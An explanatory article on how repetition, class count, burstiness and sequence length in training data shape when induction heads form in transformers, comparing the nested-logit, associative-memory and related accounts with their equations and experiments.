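# How the statistics of training data trigger the formation of induction heads

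## Induction heads, their sudden appearance, and the task used to study them

An induction head is a small circuit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predicts that the same word will follow it again. Given "A B" early in a sequence and "A" again later, it predicts B. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data, so the circuit does not rely on a stored table of which word tends to follow which. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, an AI company, reverse-engineered very small transformers and named these circuits in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

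Transformers have no induction heads when training begins. The heads usually form within a short window, which in many experiments follows a plateau, when the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) hardly falls. Whether they form at all, and how long that takes, depends on the statistics of the training data: how often items repeat within a sequence, how many different items there are, and how long the sequences are. Researchers have offered several explanations of this dependence, which partly overlap and partly conflict.

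### The circuit, step by step

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds to the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, what an early layer writes stays available to later ones. The vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a layer can write into directions that the token's own content leaves free.

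Attention moves information from one position to another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the standard form. Position *i* computes a query vector $q_i$ from its residual stream, and every position *j* up to and including *i* supplies a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. An attention head, of which a layer may run many side by side, then adds to the residual stream at position *i*

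$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

where $W_O$ is a learned matrix, and three more learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values. (The survey's version also divides each score by a constant, which makes no difference here.) The fraction on the right is the softmax function. It turns a list of scores, or logits, into positive weights that sum to one, and the network applies the same function at its output to turn the logits of the candidate answers into probabilities.

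The exponentials in the softmax matter a good deal for the theories because they make attention respond weakly to small differences in score and strongly to moderate ones. If 17 tokens have equal scores, each gets about 6% of the attention. Raising one token's score by 1 increases its share to only about 15%, but raising it by 5 increases it to about 90%.

In the first layer, the B in a sequence A B … A attends to the token directly before it, based on position alone. The layer writes A's content into a set of directions in B's residual stream. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) calls these directions a buffer because they are orthogonal to B's own content. B's position then holds both B's content and a record that A came just before it.

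In the second layer, the query from the final A matches any position whose buffer contains A's content. The buffer at B's position does, so that position gets a high score, and the final A attends to it. The head then copies B's own content to the last position, where the output layer turns it into a high logit for B.

Three quantities determine how well this works. Previous-token strength is how strongly the first layer makes each token attend to the token just before it. Matching strength is how strongly the second layer makes the query attend to the place where its own earlier copy was recorded. Read-out strength is how strongly the output layer turns the retrieved token into a prediction. Each step depends on the one before it, so the result is poor if any of the three is weak. If previous-token strength is low, B's buffer contains a mixture of everything that came earlier, and the second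 layer has little to match against even if its matching strength is high. If read-out strength is low, the prediction hardly changes even when the head retrieves the right token.

An induction head needs more than one layer of attention, because in a single layer the key at B's position can depend only on B and its place in the sequence, not on the A that came before it. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer attention-only models can only store statistics of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C becomes more likely". Their two-layer model learned the general rule by shifting the keys back by one token. They also describe a second mechanism, available to models that keep position information in the residual stream, in which the network finds the earlier A and attends to the position after it. Theories of how the head forms mostly concern the version with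 shifted keys.

### The window in which it forms

The question of why induction heads appear when they do goes back to March 2022, when Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 transformer language models, from one-layer to full-scale, through training. They could not read circuits directly from the weights of the large models, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. They fed each model a repeated string of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token and its output raised that token's logit.

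They also measured how much a model gains from the text it has already read, by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this gain stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, climbed to roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability on the correct token is about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. For the large models, the climb took up perhaps 1 or 2% of training.

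Induction heads appeared during that window, along with a bump in the loss curve. The curve had been flattening steadily, and this was the only point in training where it became steeper again. The one-layer models had no induction heads and no bump, and they gained hardly anything from context.

Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions token by token, using the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Across the window the models got much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name the paragraph repeats. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and a copying rule would predict it again.

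Two experiments link induction heads to the gain from context by more than timing. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's, which gives the network the shifted key directly. With this change, even one-layer models developed the gain from context, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. In the second, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models and found that almost all of the gain from context in small attention-only models depended on induction heads.

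The case is weaker for large models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. They had no removal experiments at full scale and only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. The window may also mark the point where a network learns to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results. Olsson and colleagues did establish that the head appears abruptly and that no scheduled change in the training procedure explains the timing. The window appeared in the same way when they trained some of the small models on a different dataset, so it was not specific to one corpus. But they did not vary the statistics of the text, which would be hard to do cleanly with natural text because repetition, vocabulary and length vary together.

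### The item-label task

Two months later Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a task that let them set each of these properties separately. Each sequence had eight pairs, each made up of an item and its label, followed by one more item, the query, whose label the network had to predict. The items were images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In "bursty" sequences the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs, and a decoy character also appeared three times, so the network could not succeed just by answering with the most common label.

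Most of the theory rests on a stripped-down version by Reddy. The images give way to random vectors. Each class *k* has a fixed centre $\mu_k$, and an item of that class is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is fresh random noise and the denominator keeps the length of the vector near one. With ε = 0 every item of a class is identical; larger values make the items of a class differ more from each other. The network shrinks too, from Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformer to two attention layers with a single head each, followed by a small classifier. The remaining knobs are these:

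| Symbol | What it sets | Value in Reddy's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of item-label pairs before the query | 8 |
| K | number of item classes in the training data | varied |
| L | number of possible labels, at most K | 32 |
| B | burstiness: how many times the query's class appears among the N pairs | varied |
| p_B | share of training sequences that are bursty | varied |
| ε | variation within a class | 0.1 unless varied |
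| α | skew of class frequencies: the class of rank *k* appears in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$ | 0 (all equal) unless varied |

A distribution with α above zero is called Zipfian. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a Zipfian distribution with α close to 1, so a few words are very common and many are rare.

The task is useful because each class keeps the same label throughout training, which gives the network two ways to answer a query. Suppose class 40 always carries label 7 and comes up as the query. The network can answer 7 by storing "class 40, label 7" in its weights, as an ordinary classifier would, and ignoring the pairs in the sequence. Or it can find the other class-40 item in the sequence and copy the label beside it, without having stored the association. Answering from the weights is in-weights learning (IWL), and answering from the sequence is in-context learning (ICL),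 a narrower sense of the term than the general gain from context that Olsson and colleagues measured. If every training sequence contains a copy of the query's class, either route can bring the loss to zero, so the training objective does not favor one over the other.

This changes once p_B drops below 1. In the remaining sequences Reddy draws all classes at random, and with 1,024 classes and eight pairs, the query's class is among the pairs less than 1% of the time. Copying then fails on nearly all of these sequences while memorising still works, and Reddy's networks always ended up memorising. Chan and colleagues, however, got strong ICL with only 90% of sequences bursty. The two results may be compatible, since some of Chan and colleagues' networks also drifted from copying towards memorising as training went on, and 1,600 classes of handwritten characters probably take much longer to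 memorise than Reddy's clean vectors.

The training sequences cannot distinguish IWL from ICL, so experimenters test each one after training, with sequences on which the other fails. In the IWL test, the query comes from a familiar class that does not appear among the context pairs, so only the weights can supply the label. The ICL test uses new classes with randomly assigned labels, so the network has to get the answer from the sequence. Chan and colleagues showed four examples each of two new characters, labeled 0 and 1, and scored only the network's preference between those two labels. Guessing is therefore right half the time, and a network that picks a label from the context without matching it to the query does no better.

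Reddy adds a swapped-label test, in which the two routes give different answers. The classes are familiar, but the sequence gives them new labels, so class 40 appears with label 3 instead of label 7. A network that relies on its weights answers 7, while one that copies from the sequence answers 3. The novel-class test shows whether a network can copy at all, and the swapped-label test shows whether it copies even when it has a stored answer. Chan and colleagues call a preference for either route a "bias" because neither answer is wrong by the standard of the training data.

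### What an account has to explain

The theories are meant to explain the results of Chan and colleagues. Raising the share of bursty sequences strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the characters, had the same effect. Burstiness and a large class count were both necessary. Giving each class several possible labels, with one label used consistently within any given sequence, also pushed networks towards ICL. Greater variation within classes did too, which surprised the researchers more. This variation makes the whole problem harder but hurts memorising more than copying. Some networks picked up ICL early and then partly lost it as IWL grew. When all classes were equally frequent, no network kept both abilities. With Zipfian frequencies and α at 1, networks memorised the most common classes and still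 copied labels for new ones, although they never memorised the rare classes. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, never rose above chance on the novel-class test, despite matching the transformer in depth, layer width and number of parameters.

Those experiments measured behaviour in a fairly deep network. Reddy linked that behaviour to the circuit by reproducing the effects of burstiness, class count, within-class variation and Zipfian frequencies in a two-layer network, where an induction head did the copying.

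There are four proposed explanations for these effects of the data. In Reddy's nested-logit account, the head forms suddenly because its three strengths are nested in the loss, so slow growth in read-out strength eventually triggers rapid growth in the other two. In the associative-memory account, the head's weight matrices are sums of input-output pairs, and a few gradient steps on suitable data are enough to store the pairs the head needs. In the diluted-attention account, an untrained network spreads its attention evenly, so the one useful position contributes less when the context is longer and more when the item repeats more often. The account derives the length of the plateau from this. In the competition account, which *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) develops, copying and memorising compete to reduce the same loss, and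 the number of classes determines which wins because it sets how long memorising takes.

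## The nested-logit account: why a long plateau ends in a sudden drop

A network learning to copy on the item-label task improves slowly for a long time, then its accuracy jumps to nearly 100% within a short stretch of training. Reddy attributes both the delay and the jump to the way the head's three strengths are nested in the loss. To support this, Reddy shrinks a trained network until little more than an induction head remains, then condenses what remains into a formula for the loss.

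### What the network learns from which data

Every token enters the network as a vector of 128 numbers, 65 for its position and 63 for its content. The sequence starts at a random point among the 65 positions, which encourages the network to learn relative positions, such as "the token just before this one", rather than fixed ones. After the two attention layers, the vector at the query's position goes into the classifier, a three-layer neural network that assigns a probability to each of the 32 labels. The classifier needs this depth to memorise the labels. With 1,024 classes, about 32 unrelated random vectors share each label, and shallower classifiers could not learn all the associations across the settings Reddy tried.

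Training used plain stochastic gradient descent. Each step adjusted the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on a random batch of 128 sequences. Reddy ran every experiment from six random starting points.

Starting from 1,024 equally common classes with one copy of the query's class in each sequence, Reddy changed one setting at a time and reproduced the effects that Chan and colleagues had found with 12 layers. As long as the classes were equally common, IWL fell as ICL rose. The network had enough capacity to memorise the classes, since it memorised all of them perfectly when the query's class appeared in the context only by chance. In the other runs it failed to memorise them because it could get the query's label from the context instead.

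Reddy suggests that the network learns to memorise and to copy at the same time, independently and at different speeds, until the loss reaches zero, and that it ends up relying mostly on whichever it learns faster. More classes and noisier classes make memorising slower, and more copies in the context make copying faster. The same explanation fits Zipfian data with an exponent of 1. Common classes appear often enough for the network to memorise them early, while errors on the many rare classes drive it to learn copying. Once it can copy, the loss is close to zero on every class and memorising stops, so it never stores the rare ones. With a steeper exponent, the rare classes contribute too little loss to drive the network to learn copying. With a flatter one, the network relies on copying only if there are enough classes to make memorising slow.

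Describing training as a race assumes that either route can solve the task alone. Reddy also trained on mixtures of sequences where this was not true, varying the share of bursty sequences (p_B) and adding a share p_C of sequences in which every class is new and has a random label.

| Training mixture | Can memorising alone reach zero loss? | Can copying alone? | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
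| Familiar classes, query's class always in the context (p_B = 1, p_C = 0) | yes | yes | depends on class count, burstiness, variation and skew |
| Familiar classes, query's class often missing from the context (p_B < 1, p_C = 0) | yes | no | memorising |
| Some new classes, query's class always in the context (p_B = 1, p_C > 0) | no | yes | copying, quickly |
| Some new classes, query's class often missing from the rest (p_B < 1, p_C > 0) | no | no | both |

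In the second row, copying alone cannot bring the loss to zero. If a tenth of the sequences lack the query's class, a network that only copies can do no better on them than spread its probability evenly over the 32 labels, which adds about 0.35 to its average loss. Memorising has no such limit. The last row shows that the architecture can support both abilities at once, so the trade-off between them in the first row comes from the data.

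For the plateau experiments, Reddy switched to the third row, with 80% new-class sequences in the main example, because the network then converges to copying quickly. These experiments therefore show how a network learns to copy when it has to, but give little evidence about whether it would copy rather than memorise when either would work.

### What happens during the slow phase

On these data, accuracy on new classes rises slowly for a while and then jumps. Just before the jump, tokens in the first layer attend evenly to everything before them, and the query's attention in the second layer has no clear pattern. Just after the jump, each token attends to the one before it, and the query attends to the correct label. So the network gets somewhat better at the task before it has any part of the circuit that solves it.

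Reddy's explanation is that the network learns to guess among the labels in its context. There are 32 possible labels, and only eight appear in any one context. A random guess from all 32 is right 1/32 of the time, or about 3%, while a random guess from the eight in the context is right 1/8 of the time. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It falls from ln 32 = 3.47 when the network guesses evenly among all the labels to ln 8 = 2.08 when it guesses evenly among the context labels, and guessing alone cannot lower it further.

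To check this, Reddy followed four quantities through training, averaging each over 1,000 test sequences:

| Progress measure | What it records | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Context-label accuracy | probability that the network answers with any label present in the context | slow phase |
| Target-labels association | total attention from the query to all the context labels, second layer | slow phase |
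| Item-label association | attention from each token to the token before it, first layer | at the jump |
| Target-item-label association | attention from the query to the correct label, second layer | at the jump |

The curves from all six runs nearly coincide when aligned at the point where accuracy passes 50%. The network first learns to name context labels, and at the same time the query in the second layer starts to favour labels over items. The two induction-head measures change only at the jump, and they change together.

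We can't tell from timing alone which of these changes causes the others. The query might have to learn to attend to labels before a head can form, since that narrows the candidates from 17 tokens to eight. Or learning to predict labels from the context might lead to the head, with attention to labels as a by-product. Or the network might need to learn to predict context labels first, then to attend to labels, and only then form the head.

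### Shrinking the network to an induction head

To separate these possibilities Reddy replaced the two attention layers, which contain nearly 100,000 weights, with a hand-built version containing three adjustable numbers. Two of them are strengths of the induction head: previous-token strength, written $s_1$ here because it belongs to the first layer, and matching strength, $s_2$. (The paper's own symbols are $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$.) The third, $s_{\text{lab}}$, is a preference for labels as such. Each token has a content vector $c$ and an initially empty buffer $b$. The attention that position *i* pays to position *j* in the two layers is

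$$A^{(1)}_{ij} \propto e^{\,s_1[j=i-1]},\qquad A^{(2)}_{ij} \propto e^{\,s_2\,(b_j\cdot c_i)\;+\;s_{\text{lab}}[i-j\ \text{odd}]}$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and ∝ means that the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The first layer fills each buffer with the average of the earlier contents, weighted by $A^{(1)}$. In the second layer the query compares its own content with every buffer. Labels and items alternate, so the labels always lie an odd number of steps before the query, and raising $s_{\text{lab}}$ makes the query prefer them without telling it which one to choose. The classifier remains the full three-layer network and trains along with the three numbers.

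This model showed the same sequence of events as the full network, except that the jump came earlier and shortened the slow phase. Reddy then fixed $s_{\text{lab}}$ at zero, so that the query could no longer favour labels as a group. The item-label and target-item-label curves did not change, and the jump still occurred. In the hand-built model, then, a head can evidently form without the query first learning to look at labels, which rules out both of the orders in which that step comes before the head. The test does not show this for the full network, because Reddy did not block attention to labels there. Fixing one part of a circuit to see whether the rest still develops has since become a separate method, called clamping, in *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024).

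The version with only $s_1$ and $s_2$ left also reproduced all the full network's effects of class count, burstiness, variation and skew on the balance between copying and memorising. This is good evidence that an induction head does the copying in the full network, because the reduced model has no other way to pick out the right label. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), another group found the same circuit in a version of this task where every sequence contains exactly one copy of the query's class. The first layer of their trained network merges each item with its label, and in the second layer the query attends strongly to one of the merged pairs.

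That leaves the possibility that the network must first learn to name context labels. Reddy tested this by removing the benefit of that step. The test used only eight labels and put all eight in every context, so guessing among the context labels was no better than guessing among all labels. Only two of six runs then found the copying solution. The other four learned slowly, along a different course, and ended at a worse solution. Learning to guess among the context labels thus appears to make the head much more likely to form, though two runs formed it without that step. To explain why, Reddy analyzed the loss.

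### The loss in terms of three strengths

The formula keeps $s_1$ and $s_2$, drops the preference for labels, and reduces the classifier to one number, the read-out strength $s_3$ (the paper's $\xi$). It assumes that the context contains one copy of the query's class, so the N pairs have N different labels. It traces the query's information through the three steps of the circuit.

In the first layer, the correct label attends to the item before it. That item's score is $s_1$, and every other token within view scores zero. A label early in the sequence has few competitors for its attention and a label late in the sequence has many, and Reddy uses N, which is also the average, for all of them. The share of attention that goes to the right item is then

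$$a=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+N}$$

With N = 8 and $s_1$ = 0, this is 1/9, so an untrained first layer already puts a little of the right item into the label's buffer. The account depends on that trace.

In the second layer, the query's match with the correct label is $y = s_2\,a$, and the formula sets its match with every other token to zero. There are 2N + 1 tokens including the query, so the correct label receives a share $e^y/(e^y+2N)$ of the attention and every other token receives $1/(e^y+2N)$. The query retrieves a mixture of label vectors with those weights. The mixture also includes the items, but the formula omits them because they contain nothing useful about the answer.

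The classifier then scores each label by comparing the mixture with a vector it has learned for that label. Let $s_3$ be how much better a learned vector fits its own label than it fits any other. The correct label's lead over a wrong label that is also in the context is the difference between their attention shares, times $s_3$. Its lead over a label that is absent from the context is its own share times $s_3$, since an absent label has no share at all. These two leads are

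$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,s_3,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,s_3$$

There are N − 1 wrong labels in the context and L − N labels outside it. Putting the leads into the softmax and taking the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability gives

$$\text{loss}=\log\!\left(1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right),\qquad y=s_2\,\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+N}$$

The name "nested logits" comes from this expression. The previous-token strength appears inside a softmax. The result multiplies the matching strength inside a second softmax, whose result multiplies the read-out strength inside a third.

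While $y$ is zero, the query attends evenly to every token. $z$ is then zero whatever the read-out strength $s_3$, so the network gives every context label the same probability. $z'$ equals $s_3/(2N+1)$, so increasing $s_3$ lowers the probability of labels absent from the context. If $s_3$ could grow without limit while $y$ stayed at zero, the loss would fall from ln L to ln N, as it does for a network that learns to guess among the context labels.

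### Why read-out strength has to come first

Gradient descent changes each strength at a speed proportional to the slope of the loss in that direction. With all three strengths at zero, the slope in the read-out direction is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_3}=-\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}=-\frac{24}{32\times 17}=-0.044$$

for N = 8 and L = 32. The factor 24/32 is the share of its probability that the untrained network wastes on labels outside the context, and 1/17 is how much attention each context label gets. The slopes for the other two strengths are exactly zero at this point. Working them out a short distance away, with the same N and L, gives approximately

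$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_2}\approx-0.0060\,s_3,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_1}\approx-0.0054\,s_2\,s_3$$

The factors arise because each component affects the prediction only through the later ones. Sharper matching brings more of the correct label to the query's position, but this changes the prediction only if the classifier can read labels, so matching strength grows only once read-out strength is positive. Sharper previous-token attention cleans up the buffers, but this changes the prediction only if the query reads the buffers and the classifier reads what the query retrieves, so previous-token strength grows only once both of the other strengths are positive.

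Read-out strength starts off growing in proportion to training time. Matching strength grows at a speed proportional to read-out strength, so it goes up with the square of time, and previous-token strength, whose speed depends on the product of the two, with the fourth power. A quantity that grows with the fourth power of time is practically invisible for a long while. When it does become visible, it acts through two exponentials at once. With matching strength at 6 and read-out strength at 8, for example, the formula gives the following as previous-token strength rises:

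| Previous-token strength | Label's attention to the item before it | Query's attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 48% | 53% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 87% | 92% | 0.02 |

Reddy calls this steep region a cliff. Gradient descent on the formula, starting with all three strengths at zero, produced a slow phase and then a sudden drop in loss. The strengths grew one after another, as the slopes predict. Read-out strength rose gradually until the network reached the edge of the cliff, and then matching and previous-token strength rose quickly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later proved that in a simplified transformer the strengths emerge in the order read-out, matching, previous-token.

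In the formula, the sudden drop can begin before the loss reaches ln 8, the lowest loss a network can achieve by guessing. If the query kept attending evenly, read-out strength would have to climb to about 50 before the loss came within 0.15 of ln 8. But the slope for matching strength overtakes the slope for read-out strength when read-out strength is between 6 and 7 and the loss is still about 3.2. The head can therefore start to form when the network has only partly learned to guess, which agrees with the early jump in the hand-built model. In a real network, how much of the plateau lies near ln N will depend on how fast the classifier learns compared with the attention layers, and a three-layer classifier with thousands of weights may not learn at the same pace as the formula's single read-out strength.

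### When every label is already in the context

Setting L = N removes the last term of the loss and with it the slope that started everything. Near zero, for N = 8, the loss becomes approximately

$$\text{loss}\approx \ln 8-0.0057\,s_2\,s_3$$

and every slope at the starting point is zero. The starting point is now a saddle, a place that is flat but from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. It falls if matching and read-out strength are both positive, and also if both are negative, because only their product matters.

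In the positive direction, the network forms the induction head. In the negative direction, the query attends less to the correct label than to the others, and the classifier favours whichever label is underrepresented in the mixture. This lowers the loss, but only weakly. The difference in attention between the correct label and another can approach 1 on the positive side, but on the negative side it cannot exceed 1/16 in magnitude, because sixteen other tokens share the attention that the correct label gives up. Reddy describes this path as a gradual approach to a sub-optimal minimum. By the formula alone, though, the loss would keep falling slowly as read-out strength became more negative, so the network may be slow rather than stuck. Simulating the formula from two points close to zero, one on each side, reproduced the two outcomes seen in the six runs.

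The same calculation explains why the runs that succeed take so much longer. If matching and read-out strength both start at 0.01, then with L = N each drives the other's growth, and they need about 800 units of training time to reach 1. With L = 32, read-out strength grows from zero to 1 on its own in about 23 units. Learning to guess therefore gives read-out strength a slope to follow from the first step. It also fixes the sign of read-out strength as positive, after which matching strength can lower the loss only by growing in the direction of an induction head.

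Reddy tested the prediction by training the full network six times for each of several combinations of N and L. The network reliably learned to copy when there were more labels than pairs (L > N), but not when the two numbers were equal (L = N). This is the strongest evidence for the account, because fewer labels should make the task easier, and the formula explains the failure at L = N without any adjustment.

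### How the data enter the formula

The first slope falls as the number of pairs N grows and rises with the number of labels L. With 32 labels, going from 8 pairs to 16 reduces it from 0.044 to 0.015, partly because the query's attention spreads over more tokens and partly because fewer labels are absent from the context. With 8 pairs, the slope cannot exceed 1/17, or about 0.059, however many labels there are.

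Burstiness is absent, as Reddy worked out only the case B = 1 and noted that the extension is straightforward. In the task every label in a sequence appears equally often, so with B copies of each class the context has N/B different labels, each with B times the attention. The first slope then becomes

$$-\frac{LB-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

The slope is 0.103 with two copies and 0.044 with one, because each context label gets double the attention and the context contains fewer distinct labels. The slope also stays nonzero at L = N when B > 1, since every context then lacks some labels. That is why Reddy needed B = 1 as well as L = N to remove the guessing stage.

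The formula explains why copying emerges suddenly and what makes it emerge sooner or later. It does not include the number of classes, the variation within classes or the skew of their frequencies. These matter in Reddy's experiments because they affect the competition between copying and memorising, which the formula leaves out. Whether memorising develops first depends on a second rate, which Reddy describes only in words and the competition account later put into equations.

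### What the formula leaves out

Reddy presents the formula as phenomenological, meaning its form comes from what the circuit must do and not from the equations that govern the network's weights. The formula ignores the randomness of training on small batches, and it treats different vectors as perfectly orthogonal, which random vectors with 63 dimensions are not. It also assigns the whole match to the correct label. In the hand-built model, when previous-token strength is low, the matching item's own position and every position after it hold a trace of that item in their buffers, so the query starts with a blurrier signal than the formula assumes. These simplifications probably affect the timing of the steps more than their order, because the order depends only on each step being useless without the next. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat,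 Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) recovered the same three strengths from gradient descent on a transformer's weights.

A bigger worry is whether the account applies to larger networks. Reddy's networks never lost the ability to copy once they had learned it. But when Singh and colleagues (2023) trained networks with 12 layers and eight heads per layer on a fixed dataset, copying faded as training went on. Reddy suggests that large networks may slowly memorise their training data and come to rely on what they have memorised. Larger models may also copy by a different mechanism.

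The account's most specific limit concerns weight tying, a common practice in which a language model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score candidate output tokens. A label's vector then fits its own label from the outset, so read-out strength starts above zero. Reddy did not use weight tying and points out that it may make the slow phase unnecessary. By the formula, matching strength would have a nonzero gradient from the first step, and read-out strength would already have the right sign. Checking whether a tied network still has a plateau is therefore a fairly direct test of the account. If it does, the wait for read-out strength to grow cannot be the cause of that plateau.

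## The associative-memory account: how a few gradient steps can build the head

The nested-logit formula treats matching strength as a single number. In a transformer, it is a property of a matrix with thousands of weights, and most ways of changing those weights do nothing useful. Gradient descent has to find the arrangement in which a token's query matches the record of that token's earlier occurrence and little else. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how this happens by treating each weight matrix as a list of stored pairs of vectors. It shows that, on suitable data, a gradient step from near-zero weights stores mostly the pairs an induction head needs.

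### A task that needs both memorising and copying

Bietti and colleagues use sequences of 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. They generate most of each sequence from a bigram table, estimated from a small Shakespeare corpus, that gives the probability of each character after any other. In every sequence, though, a few characters act as triggers. The same output character follows a trigger each time it occurs in that sequence, and the generator picks a new output character for the next sequence. If "a" and "t" are the triggers, every "a" may be followed by "b" and every "t" by "s" in one sequence, and by other characters in the next.

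The bigram table stays the same throughout training, so a network can memorise it. Memorising doesn't help with a trigger's output, which the network can't predict the first time and afterwards has to read from the context. Memorising and copying therefore handle different predictions here, whereas in Reddy's task they can give the same answer and replace each other.

In one version of the data, the triggers are the same few characters in every sequence, and in the other they are drawn at random for each sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence on, two-layer transformers predicted the output characters with over 99% accuracy for fixed triggers and 95% for random ones, while one-layer transformers reached about 55%.

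With random triggers, the second layer attended to whatever had followed any repeated character. With fixed triggers, it did so only for the triggers used in training. A network trained on data that always repeat the same few tokens therefore learns to copy only after those tokens and does not form a general induction head.

### Weight matrices as lists of pairs

An associative memory is a matrix of the form

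$$W=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,v_j\,u_i^{\top}$$

where the $u_i$ are input vectors, the $v_j$ are output vectors and $a_{ij}$ is the score of the pair. Each term $v_j u_i^{\top}$, called an outer product, is a matrix that turns $u_i$ into $v_j$ and turns any vector at right angles to $u_i$ into zero. If the input vectors are at right angles to each other, many pairs can share one matrix without interfering.

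Take three tokens A, B and C, with the vectors (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) as both inputs and outputs, and suppose that the matrix should store "A gives B", "B gives C" and "C gives A". The sum of the three outer products is

$$W=v_Bu_A^{\top}+v_Cu_B^{\top}+v_Au_C^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by A's vector picks out the first column, (0,1,0), which is B. A mixture of half A and half C gives half B and half A, because a matrix acts on each part of a sum separately. Transformers have many more than three tokens, and their vectors are only nearly at right angles. Bietti and colleagues use random vectors with 128 dimensions, which typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09, so retrieval is slightly noisy.

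In this account an induction head consists of three such memories. The first layer's key matrix pairs each position with the position before it. The second layer's key matrix pairs each trigger, as a query, with the record of that trigger in a buffer. The output matrix pairs each retrieved token with the same token as a prediction. Previous-token, matching and read-out strength are the scores of these pairs, so each can differ across positions or tokens.

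The buffer does not have to be learned. A random matrix, frozen throughout training, turns A's vector into a new vector nearly orthogonal to the old one, and the first layer adds this new vector to B's residual stream. The feed-forward layer, another matrix, can store the bigram table as one more list of pairs, with the logarithm of each probability as the score.

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) applies the same idea to attention as a whole. The keys and values in the context form a short-term memory that the attention layer rebuilds for each sequence, while the feed-forward layer holds a long-term memory that gradient descent compresses during training.

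### How one gradient step stores pairs

Suppose that a single matrix connects fixed input vectors to fixed output vectors. Bietti and colleagues calculate that a gradient step of size λ changes the score of the pair (i, j) by

$$\lambda\,p(i)\,\big[\,p(j\mid i)-\hat p(j\mid i)\,\big]$$

where $p(i)$ is how often token i is the input, $p(j\mid i)$ is how often j is then the right answer, and $\hat p(j\mid i)$ is the probability that the network currently gives to j. Scores rise for pairs that are more common than the network predicts and fall for the others.

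In the three-token example, the matrix starts at zero, so the network first gives each answer a probability of 1/3. The inputs are equally common, so one gradient step adds λ/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2λ/9 to the score of each correct pair and subtracts λ/9 from the score of each wrong one. With λ = 9, A's scores become 2 for B and −1 for each of A and C, and the softmax gives B a probability of 91%.

Inputs inside a transformer are messier, because the residual stream also carries position and the output of earlier layers. Write $\mu_k$ for the average input in the cases where k is the right answer, and $\mu$ for the average input overall. With V equally likely answers, one step from zero gives

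$$W=\frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_k v_k\,(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

so the matrix keeps only what distinguishes the cases with answer k from the average case. If each token in the example arrives with a random position's vector added to it, the average position vector appears in both $\mu_k$ and $\mu$ and cancels. The step then stores the same scores as before, and the network ignores position.

The cancellation is exact only for averages over unlimited data. Bietti and colleagues tested finite samples by estimating these averages from batches of 8,192 tokens. With five random triggers per sequence, a few batches were enough to give a usable signal about the output tokens, and higher-dimensional vectors made this easier.

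### Three steps to an induction head

The theorem applies this calculation three times. Each sequence has one trigger, all V tokens are equally likely, and the sequence stops at the trigger's second occurrence, position T. Only the prediction at position T counts towards the loss. The three matrices start at zero, and each gets one gradient step, beginning at the output end of the network.

**Output matrix.** With both key matrices at zero, attention is spread evenly, so the query's position receives the average of all the tokens in the sequence. The right answer is always among them because it followed the trigger the first time, while any other token is there only by chance. When the answer is k, the average contains 1/T more of k than usual, so the gradient step teaches the output matrix to predict k when k is retrieved. Predictions stay close to random because an even average does not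 separate the answer from the other tokens.

$\mu_k$ and $\mu$ would be equal if every sequence contained every token equally often. This was the case in Reddy's runs where the context always held all the labels, and in both accounts the gradient on read-out strength is then zero.
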